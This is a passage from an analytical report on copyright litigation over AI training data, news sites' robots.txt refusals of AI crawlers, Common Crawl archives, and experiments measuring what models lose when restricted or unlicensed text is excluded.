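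Two days later, in Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Chhabria also refused to count lost training fees. He reasoned that if fees for a transformative use counted, the fourth factor would favour the owner every time. A use is transformative if it serves a new purpose or gives the work a new character, and Chhabria thought training clearly did. He was more concerned that a model could flood the market with competing books. The plaintiffs had offered almost no evidence of this harm, so Meta won, but Chhabria warned that better-prepared plaintiffs could often win.

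Neither judge would have counted a market for training licences even if one had existed. This weakens Lemley and Noti-Victor's claim that AI companies won these two cases partly because there was no licensing market at the time. If other judges follow these rulings, the News Corp contract will not affect a startup's defence. But neither ruling binds other courts, and the settlement in Bartz ended that case before an appeals court could review Alsup's reasoning on training.

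Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over the pirated books and to destroy its copies. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* that the judge gave final approval in July 2026. Authors and publishers receive about $3,100 per book, which implies some 480,000 books. Plaintiffs in other cases already cite the per-book payment as a benchmark, according to Mills. The settlement covers past copying and does not license Anthropic to train on books in future.

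Piracy is a clearer legal danger to a small developer than other companies' deals. The bill for piracy depends on the number of books, not the size of the company. At Anthropic's settlement rate, a startup that downloaded 10,000 registered books from a shadow library would owe $31 million. It could instead buy 10,000 second-hand books for $100,000, assuming $10 each, pay to have them scanned, and rely on the part of Alsup's ruling that favoured Anthropic.

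### What the Third Circuit decided in Ross

The next major ruling came from the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) describes how three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded Ross after entering an IBM competition. They wanted lawyers to ask legal questions in plain language and receive relevant passages from court opinions. Ross already had about ten million opinions, which nobody owns, but it still had to train its software to match questions with the passages that answered them.

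Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal database, had suitable training material in its headnotes. These are short statements of the points of law in an opinion, written by Westlaw's editors and each linked to the passage it comes from. According to the ABA Journal, Westlaw refused to license the headnotes to Ross because Ross was a competitor. Ross then hired LegalEase to write about 25,000 training memos, each containing a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, graded from great to irrelevant. The writers took many of the questions from Westlaw headnotes, and the passage graded great was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

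The memos were much like the expert-written exercises that developers now use in later training, and they copied little text. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, found that they had copied 2,243 headnotes. Westlaw tells its editors to keep each headnote to 800 characters where possible, so these would come to about 1.8 million characters, or roughly three novels. A developer who trains on trillions of tokens could easily copy more than that from one publisher without noticing.

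Judge Bibas left the fair use question to a jury in 2023, but he changed his mind in *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc* (Bibas, 2025) and ruled for Thomson Reuters. *AI training copyright infringement and fair use Thomson Reuters v Ross* (Sookman, 2025) quotes his reasons on the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market. Bibas thought that Ross had meant to compete with Westlaw in legal research, and that data for training legal AI systems was an "obvious" second market that Thomson Reuters might enter.

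The Third Circuit affirmed the ruling on 29 September 2026. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) calls this the first decision by a US appeals court on AI training. Judge Montgomery-Reeves, who wrote the opinion, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Her opening summary of the holding relies on the creativity of the headnotes and on Ross's plan to compete directly with Westlaw by using them for a very similar purpose, and does not mention a licensing market. Several headlines overstated the ruling. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial work* (2026) goes on to say that such training is not fair use, and Mills presents the case as a rule against fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging.

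The court did consider the market under the fourth factor. Mills quotes its finding that "the market for licensing headnotes as text to train AI is rapidly developing". The court noted that Thomson Reuters was already training its own AI products on the headnotes, and held that the lack of licences to other companies did not disprove the market. This finding concerns one kind of legal text whose owner had a use for it. According to TechSpot, the court also considered Ross's use of the headnotes "minimally transformative at best".

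The result gives Lemley and Noti-Victor some support, because an appeals court has now counted a developing training market against a startup. The Association of American Publishers (2025) had urged the court to recognise that this market exists and is growing. Newer legal research companies evidently felt threatened, since they filed a *Brief of Amici Curiae Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms* (2025) in support of Ross.

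However, none of the reasons Mills reports is a deal signed by a large AI company. Thomson Reuters had not licensed its headnotes to other AI developers and had refused to license them to Ross. If an owner's own use of its text is enough to show a developing market, Ross would have lost on this point even if OpenAI had never paid a publisher. The ruling may raise costs for startups, but it is weak evidence that contracts between large companies are the cause.

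A judge in a chatbot case could accept both the Third Circuit's decision and the two from June 2025. Alsup and Chhabria ignored the lost fees because they considered training highly transformative, while the Third Circuit counted them in a case where it saw little transformation. In *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, Jahner (2026) lists three differences between the Ross case and the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI: Ross's system did not generate text, the headnotes were less creative than most of the works in those suits, and Ross competed more directly with the copyright owner.

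Lawyers expect the court's reasoning to be tested in those suits almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, treats the decision as a warning to chatbot makers. Authors Alliance, a group that promotes access to authors' work, argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court did fair use a disservice and misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies protection to wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea.

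*Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that the law remained unsettled on 5 November 2026. The New York cases against OpenAI are a more direct test of the acquiescence theory, because they concern a model that writes text and a defendant that has signed many of the contracts. In the meantime, the Third Circuit's decision could affect startups based outside the court's territory, because many American startups are incorporated in Delaware, where Thomson Reuters sued Ross, and a plaintiff can generally sue a company in its state of incorporation.

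### Whether anyone would sue a small developer

Jing argued in a July 2026 reply to Lemley and Noti-Victor that even if the deals weaken the fair use defence for everyone, a startup faces higher legal costs only if a copyright owner has a reason to pursue a claim against it. Jing investigated the AI industry at the US Federal Trade Commission and has since worked in private practice.

Suing a startup over training data costs a copyright owner about as much as suing OpenAI, because the owner has to question engineers, hire experts and examine the corpus in either case. But the owner can collect far less from a startup. Suppose a case costs $5 million to bring and has an even chance of success. Against a company that can pay a $100 million judgment, the expected recovery is $50 million. Against a startup with $2 million in the bank, it is $1 million, so the owner would lose $4 million on average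 by suing. Jing adds that suing a four-person company also makes a newspaper look like a bully, while suing Google or Meta lets it present itself as a defender of journalism.

Jing's evidence is that copyright owners have sued OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google, Anthropic, Stability AI, Midjourney and the music companies Suno and Udio. Almost all of these companies are rich or backed by large investors, although small AI startups are probably far more numerous. She finds the same pattern in patent law, where firms that buy patents to sue over them tend to target companies with more cash. A one-standard-deviation increase in a company's cash holdings roughly doubles its chance of being targeted, even when the cash has nothing to do with the alleged infringement.

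A list of lawsuits leaves out companies that avoided good text, or never started, because they feared being sued. Jing accepts that investors could charge more for the legal risk, but expects the effect to be small once they realise that copyright owners rarely sue poor companies. Customers may be harder to reassure than investors. Microsoft and OpenAI promised in 2023 to cover copyright claims against their paying customers, and the same promise from a startup with little money would be worth much less.

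The Ross case is also a serious problem for Jing's argument. She writes that a stricter rule hurts a small company only if someone sues it, wins and collects. Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020, and Ross closed in 2021, citing the cost of the suit, two years before any judge ruled on fair use in the case. Jing also argues that no owner would want its leading precedent to come from a case against a company that had folded. Two months after her reply appeared, Thomson Reuters won such a precedent against Ross.

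Thomson Reuters had a reason to sue that newspapers usually lack when they sue startups. Ross advertised itself against Westlaw, and some law firms had switched to it, so Thomson Reuters gained from stopping Ross even if it collected no damages. Jing's calculation leaves out this kind of plaintiff. The maker of a small general-purpose model takes few subscribers from any one publisher and probably has less to fear. A startup that builds an assistant for lawyers or pharmacists faces more risk, because the companies that own the best text in those fields increasingly sell their own AI tools.

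Such owners may also refuse to sell, as Westlaw did, and then a startup cannot avoid the legal risk by buying a license. Jing considers exclusive contracts the more lasting threat to competition and says existing antitrust law can deal with them. There is little evidence that the known publisher deals are exclusive. In Ross, the owner that refused wanted the text for its own use, much as X now restricts other companies' use of its posts.

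Jing also concedes that collective licensing could make small companies worth suing. If a collective could bring standardised claims at a cost of $200,000 each, suing the startup with $2 million would yield an average profit of $800,000. Some patent owners already work this way, sending thousands of nearly identical demand letters to small businesses and settling for a few thousand dollars each.

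A collective would also strengthen the legal claim against unlicensed training. A published price that any developer can pay is much better evidence that a startup could have bought a licence than confidential contracts between large companies, as the 1994 Texaco case showed. Collective licences could therefore make lawful text affordable for small developers while making unlicensed training riskier for them. So far, the collectives have taken action against large companies. The Danish publishers announced their suit against OpenAI, and GEMA, the German music rights society, sued OpenAI and Suno.

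Lemley and Noti-Victor's theory applies mainly to US law. The EU's right to mine text does not depend on market harm, so a contract between OpenAI and Axel Springer does not narrow that right for other developers. Such deals might narrow it indirectly if the prospect of payment encourages more publishers to reserve their rights.

### The exposure that comes with publishing

Developers who publish a corpus also distribute copies, which US copyright law treats as a separate act from making them, and the June 2025 rulings did not excuse it. Judge Chhabria left open a claim that Meta had distributed the authors' books to others while downloading them. A developer who posts a corpus of whole books distributes them on purpose, and anyone who downloads it can read them, which makes it harder to argue that the use is transformative.

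By Jing's reasoning, these developers are partly protected. At Anthropic's rate, the roughly 190,000 pirated books in Books3, a dataset that EleutherAI included in the Pile, would cost about $590 million. No non-profit could pay that, so an owner would gain more from demanding removal, as some did with the Pile. American universities also have some protection by statute, because a court cannot award fixed damages per work if their staff reasonably believed that their copying was fair use. But this protection covers only making copies, so a team that also publishes the corpus cannot count on it.

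A developer can publish a list of web addresses instead, along with the code for collecting the pages. This avoids distributing the text, but some pages will have changed or become inaccessible by the time anyone tries to rebuild the corpus.

The legal risk from a model's weights depends on memorisation. In its May 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that weights can infringe if the model has memorised substantial protected text. In that case, anyone who copies the weights could also be infringing. European courts disagreed in November 2025. The English High Court decided that Stability AI's downloadable image model was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because it did not store them. A week later, in GEMA's suit against OpenAI, a Munich court held that song lyrics memorised in a model's weights were copies.

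A closed developer can deal with memorisation after training. Alsup noted that Anthropic runs software between Claude and its users that blocks infringing passages. Someone who downloads a model's weights can leave out any such filter, and the developer cannot recall the file if a court later objects to it, so the developer has to prevent memorisation before release. Meta, which published Llama's weights, did this well enough to win in Kadrey, where the plaintiffs' expert could not get the model to reproduce more than 50 words from any of their books. For its 2025 models, the Apertus team left a small share of tokens out of the learning calculation, which makes it harder for a model to learn long passages word for word.

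## What access restrictions do to the freely available web

Peukert predicted that writers who gain nothing from AI would withdraw their work, leaving smaller developers with older and narrower text. Large open corpora consist mostly of pages that websites let a crawler copy, so widespread refusals could have this effect even without exclusive contracts. Researchers have measured the refusals closely, but they know much less about how far the refusals have changed the text that open developers train on.

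### The 2024 audit

The Data Provenance Initiative published the earliest large audit, *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024). It examined about 14,000 websites behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three open corpora made from Common Crawl. About 4,000 were the largest suppliers of text, and the other 10,000 were a random sample. The team used the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages, to recover each site's robots.txt file and terms of service month by month from January 2016 to April 2024.

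Longpre and colleagues counted a token as restricted if its website fully refused at least one crawler on a list of those run by AI companies and web archives. About 1% of the tokens in the three corpora were restricted in mid-2023, and 5% to 7% were in April 2024. On the largest sites, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. News sites accounted for much of the rise. By April 2024, nearly 45% of the tokens from large news sites were restricted, up from 3%.

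This measure overstates the loss to open developers, because a site that refuses only OpenAI counts as restricted even though Common Crawl can still copy it. Among the largest sites in C4, those refusing OpenAI supplied 25.9% of the tokens, and those refusing Common Crawl supplied 13.3%.

Terms of service are stricter than robots.txt files. About 45% of C4's tokens came from sites whose terms restrict crawling or AI use. Most crawlers ignore such terms, though Longpre and colleagues note that a site's owner might be able to enforce them in court.

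### Reputable news sites refuse far more often

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues asked whether reliable and unreliable news sites differ in what they let AI crawlers copy. They classified the sites using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, whose reviewers assess news sites for political bias and accuracy. The reputable group had 3,369 sites with high ratings for factual reporting and credibility. The misinformation group had 710 sites marked as questionable or conspiratorial and rated low on both counts. They excluded sites with middling ratings.

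The team compiled a list of 63 AI crawlers and fetched every site's robots.txt file from seven locations around the world. Of the reputable sites, 60.0% refused at least one AI crawler entirely, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Reputable sites named an average of 15.5 AI crawlers in their files, while misinformation sites named 0.77. The percentages exclude sites without a valid robots.txt file, which crawlers may treat as open. Including every working site changes them to about 58% and 7%.

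Old copies of the files show that 23% of reputable sites refused an AI crawler in September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot. The share reached 50% by January 2024 and nearly 60% by May 2025. Among misinformation sites, it rose only from 4.6% to 9.2%.

For open corpora, the refusals that matter most are those aimed at CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. The May 2025 files give these rates for four of the main AI crawlers:

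| Crawler name | Operator | Reputable sites refusing it | Misinformation sites refusing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| CCBot | Common Crawl | 48.3% | 3.1% |
| Google-Extended | Google | 43.7% | 3.1% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | 42.2% | 3.0% |

Popularity could explain some of the gap. Well-known sites have more staff to maintain such files, and reputable outlets tend to be better known. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared the popularity of the reputable and misinformation sites that refuse AI crawlers. The two groups looked alike only among roughly the 10,000 most visited websites, so they concluded that popularity alone does not explain the difference. This check is weak because only 45 misinformation sites refused any crawler and because it does not compare refusal rates among equally popular sites. The team also inspected the misinformation sites in the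 top 10,000 by hand. Of the 14 they could reach, four (29%) refused an AI crawler, which is three times the rate for misinformation sites in general and about half the rate for reputable ones. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that popularity explains only part of the gap.

A robots.txt file is only a request, but a server can also refuse to send a page. To test for this, the researchers requested each home page under a neutral name and then under the names of two Anthropic crawlers, ClaudeBot and Anthropic-AI. ClaudeBot was refused by 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the misinformation sites, and Anthropic-AI by 18.0% and 10.2%. Misinformation sites are therefore less open in practice than their robots.txt files imply, at least to Anthropic. The researchers did not test CCBot's name, so the results do not show how many of these sites block Common Crawl.

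The ratings rest on human judgement and mostly cover English-language media. More importantly for open developers, Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues measured permissions and did not examine any training corpus. They say they cannot link a site's refusal to whether it appears in one.

### Refusals on the rest of the web

A second team reached a similar result with a larger set of sites. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found that 55.4% of news outlets with high ratings for factual reporting refused GPTBot, compared with 8.4% of those with mixed ratings and 3.7% of those with low ones. Outlets with mixed ratings were thus much closer to the unreliable sites than to the reliable ones. But both teams took their ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, so the second result does not independently confirm those ratings.

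Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also checked the million most visited websites in September 2025. Of these, 9.5% fully refused CCBot and 10.6% fully refused GPTBot. The share refusing GPTBot was 25.2% among the top thousand sites and 4.0% among shopping sites.

Refusals are even rarer among ordinary websites. For *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) crawled 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. The share that had opted out of AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Sites on a popularity ranking opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest.

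Many of those opt-outs came from a platform's default setting rather than a site owner's decision. Around August 2026 the e-commerce platform Shoptet began adding a line to its customers' robots.txt files that allows search engines and refuses AI training, unless the shop owner changes the setting. This default produced 78% of the Czech opt-outs, and without it the Czech rate would have been 0.84%. Lawenda found that opt-outs reach 60% to 95% of a platform's sites when they are on by default, but at most 2.1% when owners have to switch them on. Shoptet's line does not block CCBot, so the shops are still in Common Crawl, and developers who build a corpus from the archive have to decide whether to respect the opt-outs. Doing so would remove text about products and prices, not news.

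Lawenda also found that the usual way of counting opt-outs is flawed, because lists of websites drawn from Common Crawl leave out many of the sites that refuse its crawler. To measure the effect, Lawenda took 10,000 random addresses from Slovakia's official registry, which lists every registered domain in the country's zone. Among working sites, 2.94% of those on the Common Crawl list opted out, compared with 4.78% of those missing from it. The list had missed about a third of Slovak opt-outs. The 2024 audit largely avoided this problem because its three corpora come from crawls that ended before OpenAI announced GPTBot.

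### From Common Crawl to a training corpus

A refusal affects an open model only if it changes what is left after the developer filters the archive, and the filters remove most of it. For its Dolma 3 corpus, AI2 started with 104 Common Crawl releases up to the end of 2024, which contained 252.6 billion documents (*Olmo 3*, 2025). Simple rules removed spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repeated text, and anything not in English, leaving 38.8 billion documents.

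The team then deleted exact copies, since Common Crawl saves many of the same pages repeatedly, which reduced the pool to 12.8 billion. Next, they looked for near copies, such as documents that appear on several sites under different headers and footers, and kept only the most recently crawled version, which left 9.8 billion. Finally, they deleted long passages that recur across pages, such as menus. This removed 14% of the remaining text and left about 8 trillion tokens.

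Before training, the team used software to sort the pages in this pool into 24 topics and, within each topic, 20 quality bands. To decide how much of each topic to use, the researchers trained many tiny models on different mixtures, tested them, and used the scores to predict which mixture would work best. They then drew more heavily on the better bands. The final mix included text from about 3.15 billion web pages, or one in 80 of the starting documents.

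| Source in Dolma 3's main training mix | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Program code from GitHub | 409 billion | 6.9% |
| Web pages on mathematics | 152 billion | 2.6% |
| Papers from arXiv, with their formulas | 51 billion | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 2.5 billion | 0.04% |

AI2 trained its quality classifier to prefer text that resembles conversations with chatbots and plain-language explanations, with ordinary web pages as the bad examples, so the score does not measure accuracy. A clear explanation of something false could score higher than a dense court report from a good newspaper. FineWeb-Edu, a popular subset of the English web corpus FineWeb, selects pages for educational value instead. A language model rated half a million passages, and a smaller program trained to imitate those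 ratings scored the rest. Nemotron-CC, the main source for Soofi S, has its own quality tiers. *CuraWeb* (2026) proposes choosing pages for quality, low repetition and diversity at the same time.

Such choices can change the share of news in a corpus by as much as widespread refusals would. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the English version of C4 leans heavily towards Wikipedia, patents and US news. Yet Longpre and colleagues estimated that news and periodicals supplied about 12% of C4's tokens and 23% of Dolma's, although both corpora come from Common Crawl. The estimates have wide margins of error, and the crawls date from different years, but refusals cannot explain the difference, since hardly any websites refused crawling when Common Crawl collected the pages.

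### Why a refusal does not empty the old crawls

When a newspaper starts refusing CCBot, its pages remain in earlier Common Crawl releases. The web filters that AI2 describes do not include a check for sites that have since refused AI crawlers, although its separate PDF crawler obeyed robots.txt. So a newspaper that first refused CCBot in September 2023 could be missing from only the last 16 months that Dolma 3 covers. FineWeb also keeps old text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that over 20% of the tokens FineWeb-Edu had gathered before 2024 came from pages that their sites had closed to CCBot by August 2025. Their sample covered only popular sites, which refuse more often, so the share for the whole dataset is probably lower.

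*Apertus* (2025) reports that its team removed pages from older crawls if the websites now refuse crawlers. The team ranked websites by how much text they had contributed to FineWeb and its multilingual successor, then checked their current robots.txt files. It kept the text where it could not find a file. Refusals fully affect open developers who follow this practice at once, while other open developers will be affected gradually as the old pages go out of date.

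The old crawls also contain paywalled articles. According to PPC Land, Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic on 4 November 2025 that Common Crawl's archives hold millions of them from major news organisations, and that companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon had been able to train on them. Many news sites send the full article to every visitor and rely on a script in the browser to hide it from non-subscribers. CCBot saves the page without running the script, so it gets the whole text.

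Common Crawl's director replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025), denying that the crawler goes behind paywalls, logs in to websites or uses any method to evade restrictions. Both accounts can be true, because a crawler that never logs in can still collect paywalled articles unless the publisher's server checks for a subscription before sending them. Skrenta does not address this case.

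Reisner also accused Common Crawl of misleading publishers about deletions. Skrenta rejected the accusation but confirmed that the old pages stay in the archives. Common Crawl says it cannot edit its archive files after publication, so it responds to a removal request by leaving the site out of later crawls and hiding the old pages from its public search tools. The text may therefore still be in the archives even if a search returns no captures. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that The Atlantic found articles from The New York Times and Danish publishers still available after Common Crawl had agreed to remove them.

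Nobody has published the number of paywalled articles in the open corpora. Longpre and colleagues estimated that sites with some kind of paywall supplied about 4% of C4's tokens, 5% of RefinedWeb's and 11% of Dolma's. These figures are a rough upper limit on the share of paywalled text, because such sites also publish free pages. Even so, some of the text that OpenAI licensed from newspapers has probably been in the free archive for years. This weakens the case that older articles give licensees a lasting advantage, though open developers who use them take a legal risk that a licence would remove.

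Publishers now also want text that has already been collected to be deleted. In April 2026 the News/Media Alliance wrote to Common Crawl on behalf of 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, and asked it to honour their requests to remove content from dozens of websites (Bloomberg, *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI*, 2026). In June the trade body Digital Content Next sent a cease-and-desist letter that also demanded the removal of its members' articles from existing datasets. Tobitt reports that a single entry in Common Crawl's public opt-out list covers more than 900 news sites.

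If Common Crawl did delete its old files, the copies in Dolma 3 and FineWeb would survive, as would the copies AI companies keep on their own servers. The deletion would hurt developers who had not yet downloaded the archive. A legal victory over a free archive could therefore favour the established companies that publishers most want to restrain.

### What researchers have measured in the corpora

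Only one of these studies looks for the effect of refusals in the text itself. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the parts of FineWeb that come from 2020 and 2025 crawls. The share of tokens from news outlets rated high for factual reporting fell from 0.46% to 0.26%.

The size of the fall is consistent with the refusals. If 48% of reputable sites refuse CCBot, as in the May 2025 files, and all sites supply equal amounts of text, then the 0.46% share should shrink to about 0.24%. But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that refusals caused the change, and they could not have shown it by comparing two dates. Common Crawl takes a different sample of the web each time, some publishers have tightened their paywalls or closed, and a few large sites could account for much of such a small share.

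They also report that the share of text from hyperpartisan websites, those whose links were shared mostly by registered Democrats or mostly by registered Republicans on Twitter, rose from 27.7% to 31.0% between 2020 and 2025. These must be shares of text from the roughly 15,000 websites with a partisanship score, since most websites have none. The paper's discussion section gives much larger increases between the periods before and after 2023, of 54.6% for left-leaning sites and 43.5% for right-leaning ones. The results section gives a relative rise of only 12.1%, so the direction of the change is better supported than its size.

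Bouchaud and Ramaciotti give no figure for the share of FineWeb that comes from outlets with low factual ratings, and a partisan outlet is not necessarily an inaccurate one. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not examine a corpus. The claim that open corpora now contain a larger share of misinformation is therefore an inference from the robots.txt files. For example, if Common Crawl used to save ten articles from reputable sites for every article from a misinformation site, and 48% of the reputable sites and 3% of the misinformation sites then refused CCBot, the ratio in new crawls would drop to a little over five to one. The ratio would change much less in a corpus that combines new crawls with ten years of old ones, and quality filters could push it either way.

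Freely available web text has not shown the feared decline in educational quality. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti scored 10,000 passages from every FineWeb release since 2015 with the model that selects pages for FineWeb-Edu. The average share of text that qualified rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards. The model's score is a poor guide to accuracy about current events, so reliable news could still have been lost. Experiments are needed to show how more educational text or less reliable news would affect a trained model.

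### Closed developers meet many of the same refusals

Free crawling has become harder for closed developers too. In May 2025, reputable news sites refused GPTBot slightly more often than CCBot, and Google's and Anthropic's AI crawlers slightly less often. If OpenAI used only its own crawler, its data would have about the same skew as that of an open developer who relies on Common Crawl. The companies appear to comply with these refusals, at least in part. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two 2025 studies in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed robots.txt, but Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues summarise one of the same studies as finding only moderate compliance by AI crawlers.

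Closed companies can get around the refusals in ways that most open developers cannot, most clearly by signing contracts with publishers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that The Wall Street Journal, the New York Post, The Times, Bild, The Washington Post and Le Monde admitted OpenAI's crawlers in September 2025 while refusing other companies'. The first three belong to News Corp and Bild to Axel Springer, both of which had signed with OpenAI. On these sites, a licence gave one company access that the rest of the market lacked, even where the contract let the publisher sell to others. For new articles, this is stronger evidence of a skewed web than the overall rates of refusal.

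Many sites that block GPTBot still allow ChatGPT-User, which opens pages for users. If a company trains on its users' conversations, text from those pages could still end up in its training data. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti raise this possibility but do not show that it happens.

An open developer could try running its own crawler. In the 2024 audit, websites refused lesser-known companies far less often than OpenAI, because website owners did not know the names of those companies' crawlers. Sites with only 4.9% of the tokens among C4's largest sources refused Cohere's crawler. This option has become less useful as publishers have lengthened their lists, and it does not work on sites that refuse every unknown crawler. Some publishers now also restrict archives that have no AI product. By May 2026, more than 340 local news sites in the United States had limited the Internet Archive's access, according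 to a Nieman Lab count reported by Techdirt, and several national publishers had done the same because they feared AI companies would copy the archive. Researchers rely on the Internet Archive for old robots.txt files, so these limits could also make it harder to track the growth of restrictions on the web.

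## What a model loses without restricted text

Because training is expensive, most published comparisons of models with and without restricted text use models far smaller than commercial ones. They also test two rules that exclude very different amounts of text. Obeying robots.txt removes the pages of sites that refuse AI crawlers but keeps most of the web, while accepting only public-domain and openly licensed text removes most of it.

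### How to measure the loss

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured the effect of obeying robots.txt. They work at EPFL and ETH Zürich, two of the Swiss institutions behind Apertus. They took FineWeb-Edu, fetched each website's January 2025 robots.txt file, and deleted every page from sites that refused the AI crawlers on their list, including pages that Common Crawl had copied years before the refusal. The corpus shrank by 8%, and the sites that lost the most pages mainly covered news, science and health.

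They call the difference in scores the "data compliance gap". For any test, it is:

gap = score of the model trained with the refused text − score of the model trained without it

A positive gap means a model performs worse without restricted text. The gap varies with model size, training length and the test, so the same model can have a gap in medicine and none in history.

In the main comparison, two models with 1.5 billion parameters each learned from 100 billion tokens, one with restricted text included and the other with it filtered out. Over ten tests of general knowledge and common sense, the model with restricted text averaged 42.5%, slightly below the filtered model's 42.8%.

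The filtered model is ahead only because of one test, WinoGrande, in which a model picks which of two words fits a blank. The filtered model scored 57.5% and the other model 52.2%, where guessing would get 50%. On the remaining nine tests, the filtered model averaged 41.1% and the other 41.4%. Differences this small can arise by chance between two training runs.

Some tests could not have revealed a gap because the models were too weak for them. CommonsenseQA offers five answers to each question, and the two models scored 20.8% and 20.2%, about the same as guessing. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that models of this size learn few facts and give noisy results. They did find a loss on two groups of questions in another test, Pinocchio. One group asks about facts from tables and lists, and the other alters true claims to mislead the model.

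They then removed the sites of 1,158 news publishers, which held another 4% of the tokens. The model's general score barely changed, and it did no worse on political claims or on facts that change over time, where newspapers should help most. They explain this by noting that other sites republish the news. Before filtering, 0.354% of the documents in the corpus shared a passage of 50 consecutive tokens with a New York Times article. After filtering, 0.267% still did, about three quarters of the original share. Some of these documents were personal blogs whose owners had pasted in whole articles.

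The experiment therefore measures what a developer loses by obeying robots.txt. A model would lose more if the newspapers' reporting were entirely absent from its training data, but the smaller loss is the relevant one for a developer deciding whether to respect refusals.

### Everyday knowledge and academic knowledge

EleutherAI and its partners set a much stricter rule for *The Common Pile v0.1*, accepting only text in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. That excludes text under Creative Commons licences that forbid commercial use. They also left out text written by language models, including the free synthetic corpora that other open developers use, because nobody has settled whether a model trained on unlicensed work can produce openly licensed text.

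The corpus has 30 sources, including research papers, patents, court decisions, program code, Wikipedia, books published before 1929 and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos. It contains few ordinary web pages. The team searched 52 Common Crawl releases for pages with a Creative Commons mark, then checked the thousand largest sites by hand, because the mark can apply to a single photograph on a page whose text is all rights reserved.

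To test the corpus, the Common Pile team trained identical models of 1.7 billion parameters, each on 28 billion tokens from a different dataset. One dataset was Comma, a filtered version of the Common Pile that gives more weight to the better sources. Another was FineWeb, which includes web text regardless of licence. The FineWeb model did best on most of the seven tests. The Comma model did best on MMLU, which covers school and professional subjects, and on ARC, which tests school science. It did significantly worse on HellaSwag, which asks for the sensible continuation of an everyday scene, on PIQA, which tests practical knowledge of objects, and on CommonsenseQA.

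The team suspects a shortage of personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies and sports, which earlier research had linked to HellaSwag scores. By contrast, the filter that Fan and colleagues applied raised the share of personal blogs and reduced the share of news and science pages. Someone who writes about repairing bicycles rarely blocks crawlers or attaches an open licence, so the robots.txt rule keeps the page but the licence rule removes it, and newspaper contracts would do little to replace it.

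*The Common Pile v0.1* also covers two larger models, both with 7 billion parameters. Comma v0.1-1T, trained on 1 trillion tokens, beat models of the same size and training length, including Meta's first Llama model and MPT-7B, on more than half of the tests. It was far better at writing code but again lagged on HellaSwag and PIQA. The other models date from 2023, when developers knew less about training, so the comparison makes the corpus look better than it is. The 1.7-billion-parameter experiment is fairer because only the data changed.

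### Facts that few other pages contain

Republished articles and rival accounts can replace a missing newspaper report on an election, but other kinds of knowledge have fewer substitutes. To look for these kinds, Fan and colleagues trained a model on 1.6 trillion tokens of filtered text, then trained four versions of it on another 100 billion tokens each. One version received only filtered text, and each of the other three also received the refused pages from one field. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

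| Refused text added at the end | News facts (Reuters-QA) | Biomedical research (PubMedQA) | Public health and science (Pinocchio) | School and college science (SciQ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 61.4 | 44.5 | 90.0 |
| News | 64.6 | 61.2 | 44.7 | 90.2 |
| Medicine | 65.1 | 63.0 | 46.9 | 90.0 |
| Mathematics and science | 65.3 | 61.6 | 45.6 | 90.0 |

Only the medical text clearly improved scores in its own field, by 1.6 points on PubMedQA and 2.4 on Pinocchio's health and science questions. Some of the gain could be chance, since adding mathematics pages raised the Pinocchio score by 1.1 points. The nine medical sites also supplied much more text, about 10 billion tokens, compared with 1 billion from the ten news sites and 1.4 billion from the six mathematics and science sites. News and science might have shown a gain too if the team had added as much of them.

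Even so, the amount of medical text was small. The team mixed the pages in at their natural share of a 4.5-trillion-token corpus, about 0.2%. A few hundred million tokens of specialist text at the end of training may therefore be enough to change a specialist score, whereas no amount of newspaper text changed the general scores.

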